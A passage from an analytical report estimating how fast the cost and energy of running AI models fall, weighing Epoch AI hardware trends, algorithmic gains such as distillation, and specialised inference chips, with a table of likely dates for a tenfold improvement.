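Estimates of the trend have also changed. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* gave a doubling time of 3.0 years for the energy efficiency of machine-learning GPUs. At that rate, a tenfold gain would take ten years instead of 6.8. Epoch AI's announcement of its hardware database gave a 30 per cent annual improvement in cost-effectiveness, compared with 49 per cent now, but the two figures measure different things because the newer one weights chips by how much buyers spent on them. A forecast that names a single year for a tenfold gain is therefore more precise than the data allow.

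### Progress in algorithms

Better models and software have lowered the cost of a given accuracy much faster than chips have. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, though unevenly across tasks. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms account for a threefold gain each year. They removed the estimated effects of competition and hardware prices from the total, so their result depends on the hardware estimate. If hardware improved 1.49-fold a year rather than 1.3-fold, the algorithmic gain would fall to about 2.6-fold.

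*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post whose writer admits to no experience of training language models, accepts the threefold figure for running models but disputes similar figures for training them. The post credits most of the reduction in running costs to distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. As the largest models improve, so do the small models distilled from them, which can soon do work that previously needed an expensive model. If that is right, the trend could slow without further improvements to the largest models.

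The post also argues that the gains from tuning software for a particular chip are limited, because no program can use more than 100 per cent of a chip and no number format can go below one bit. It warns against counting the same gain twice. For example, engineers might adapt a model to a narrower format that a new chip supports, cutting the price by a factor of 1.3. An analyst might then record this gain as both better hardware and a better algorithm, and multiply the two.

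The post roughly breaks down the fall in the cost of training GPT-2. OpenAI spent about $43,000 in 2019, and the open-source program nanochat now matches the model's score for $73, about 600 times less. The post suggests factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from software tuning and 8 from better training data. These are guesses that multiply to the right total, and they concern training, but they show that chips may account for only a small part of a fall in cost that looks like the result of cheaper computing.

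Other estimates are far higher, such as the one in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, but such calculations can be unstable. In the discussion of that estimate, one critic lists results from 1.15 to more than 10¹⁶, depending on choices that shouldn't matter much.

None of this progress should count in favour of specialised chips, because a GPU owner can run the better model too. It is a disadvantage for a hardwired chip, which cannot switch models. If a chip used a third to a sixth of a GPU's energy when new, as the HC1 probably does, and better models cut the GPU's energy for the same accuracy threefold a year, the GPU would catch up in 1 to 1.6 years. This is why Taalas's plan to put a new model into silicon within two months matters.

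### Likely dates for the four meanings

Whether a tenfold gain is plausible depends on which of the four meanings from the opening section is used. The dates in the table count from December 2026. The dates for later hardware start from Epoch AI's trends, which reach tenfold in late 2032 for cost and late 2033 for energy. These dates also allow for some slowing, because the gains from formats and instructions are nearly used up. The last row combines a hardware gain of 1.4-fold a year with the interval of 1.54- to 6.75-fold that Gundlach and colleagues found for algorithms on one science test.

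| Ten times better than what? | Evidence for | Evidence against | Likely date or range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A GPU of the same year, on a busy server with equally good answers | Physics allows about ninefold with stacked memory; the HC1 probably uses a third to a sixth of a B200's energy | Jalapeño is at most slightly ahead of Rubin; the HC1's lead shrinks at equal accuracy | Up to 2× for programmable chips and 1.5–6× for hardwired ones until 2030; 10× unlikely before the mid-2030s |
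| Today's hardware, in some later year | Peak performance grows 40% a year per watt and 49% per dollar; Rubin doubled the GB300's tokens per megawatt | Memory bandwidth per watt grows only 19% a year; manufacturing gains are slowing | 2032–2036, or about 2040 if bandwidth per watt sets the pace |
| A GPU at one chosen speed per user | Jalapeño was 54 to 104 times ahead at the GPU's fastest speed in OpenAI's tests | The lead was 1.5–1.9× at highest throughput, and speculative decoding would shrink the larger ratios | Already reached |
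| Today's cost of a given accuracy, including better models and software | Prices at equal performance fell more than tenfold in two years | Falls differ widely between tasks, and some came from competition | 2028, or between late 2027 and late 2029 |

Specialised chips could bring the second date forward. If a chip is twice as efficient as the GPUs of its year, those GPUs need to improve only fivefold for the chip to be ten times as efficient as today's GPUs. At 40 per cent a year, that takes 4.8 years, until autumn 2031. Each doubling from specialisation equals about two years of ordinary progress, provided the chip reaches customers on time.
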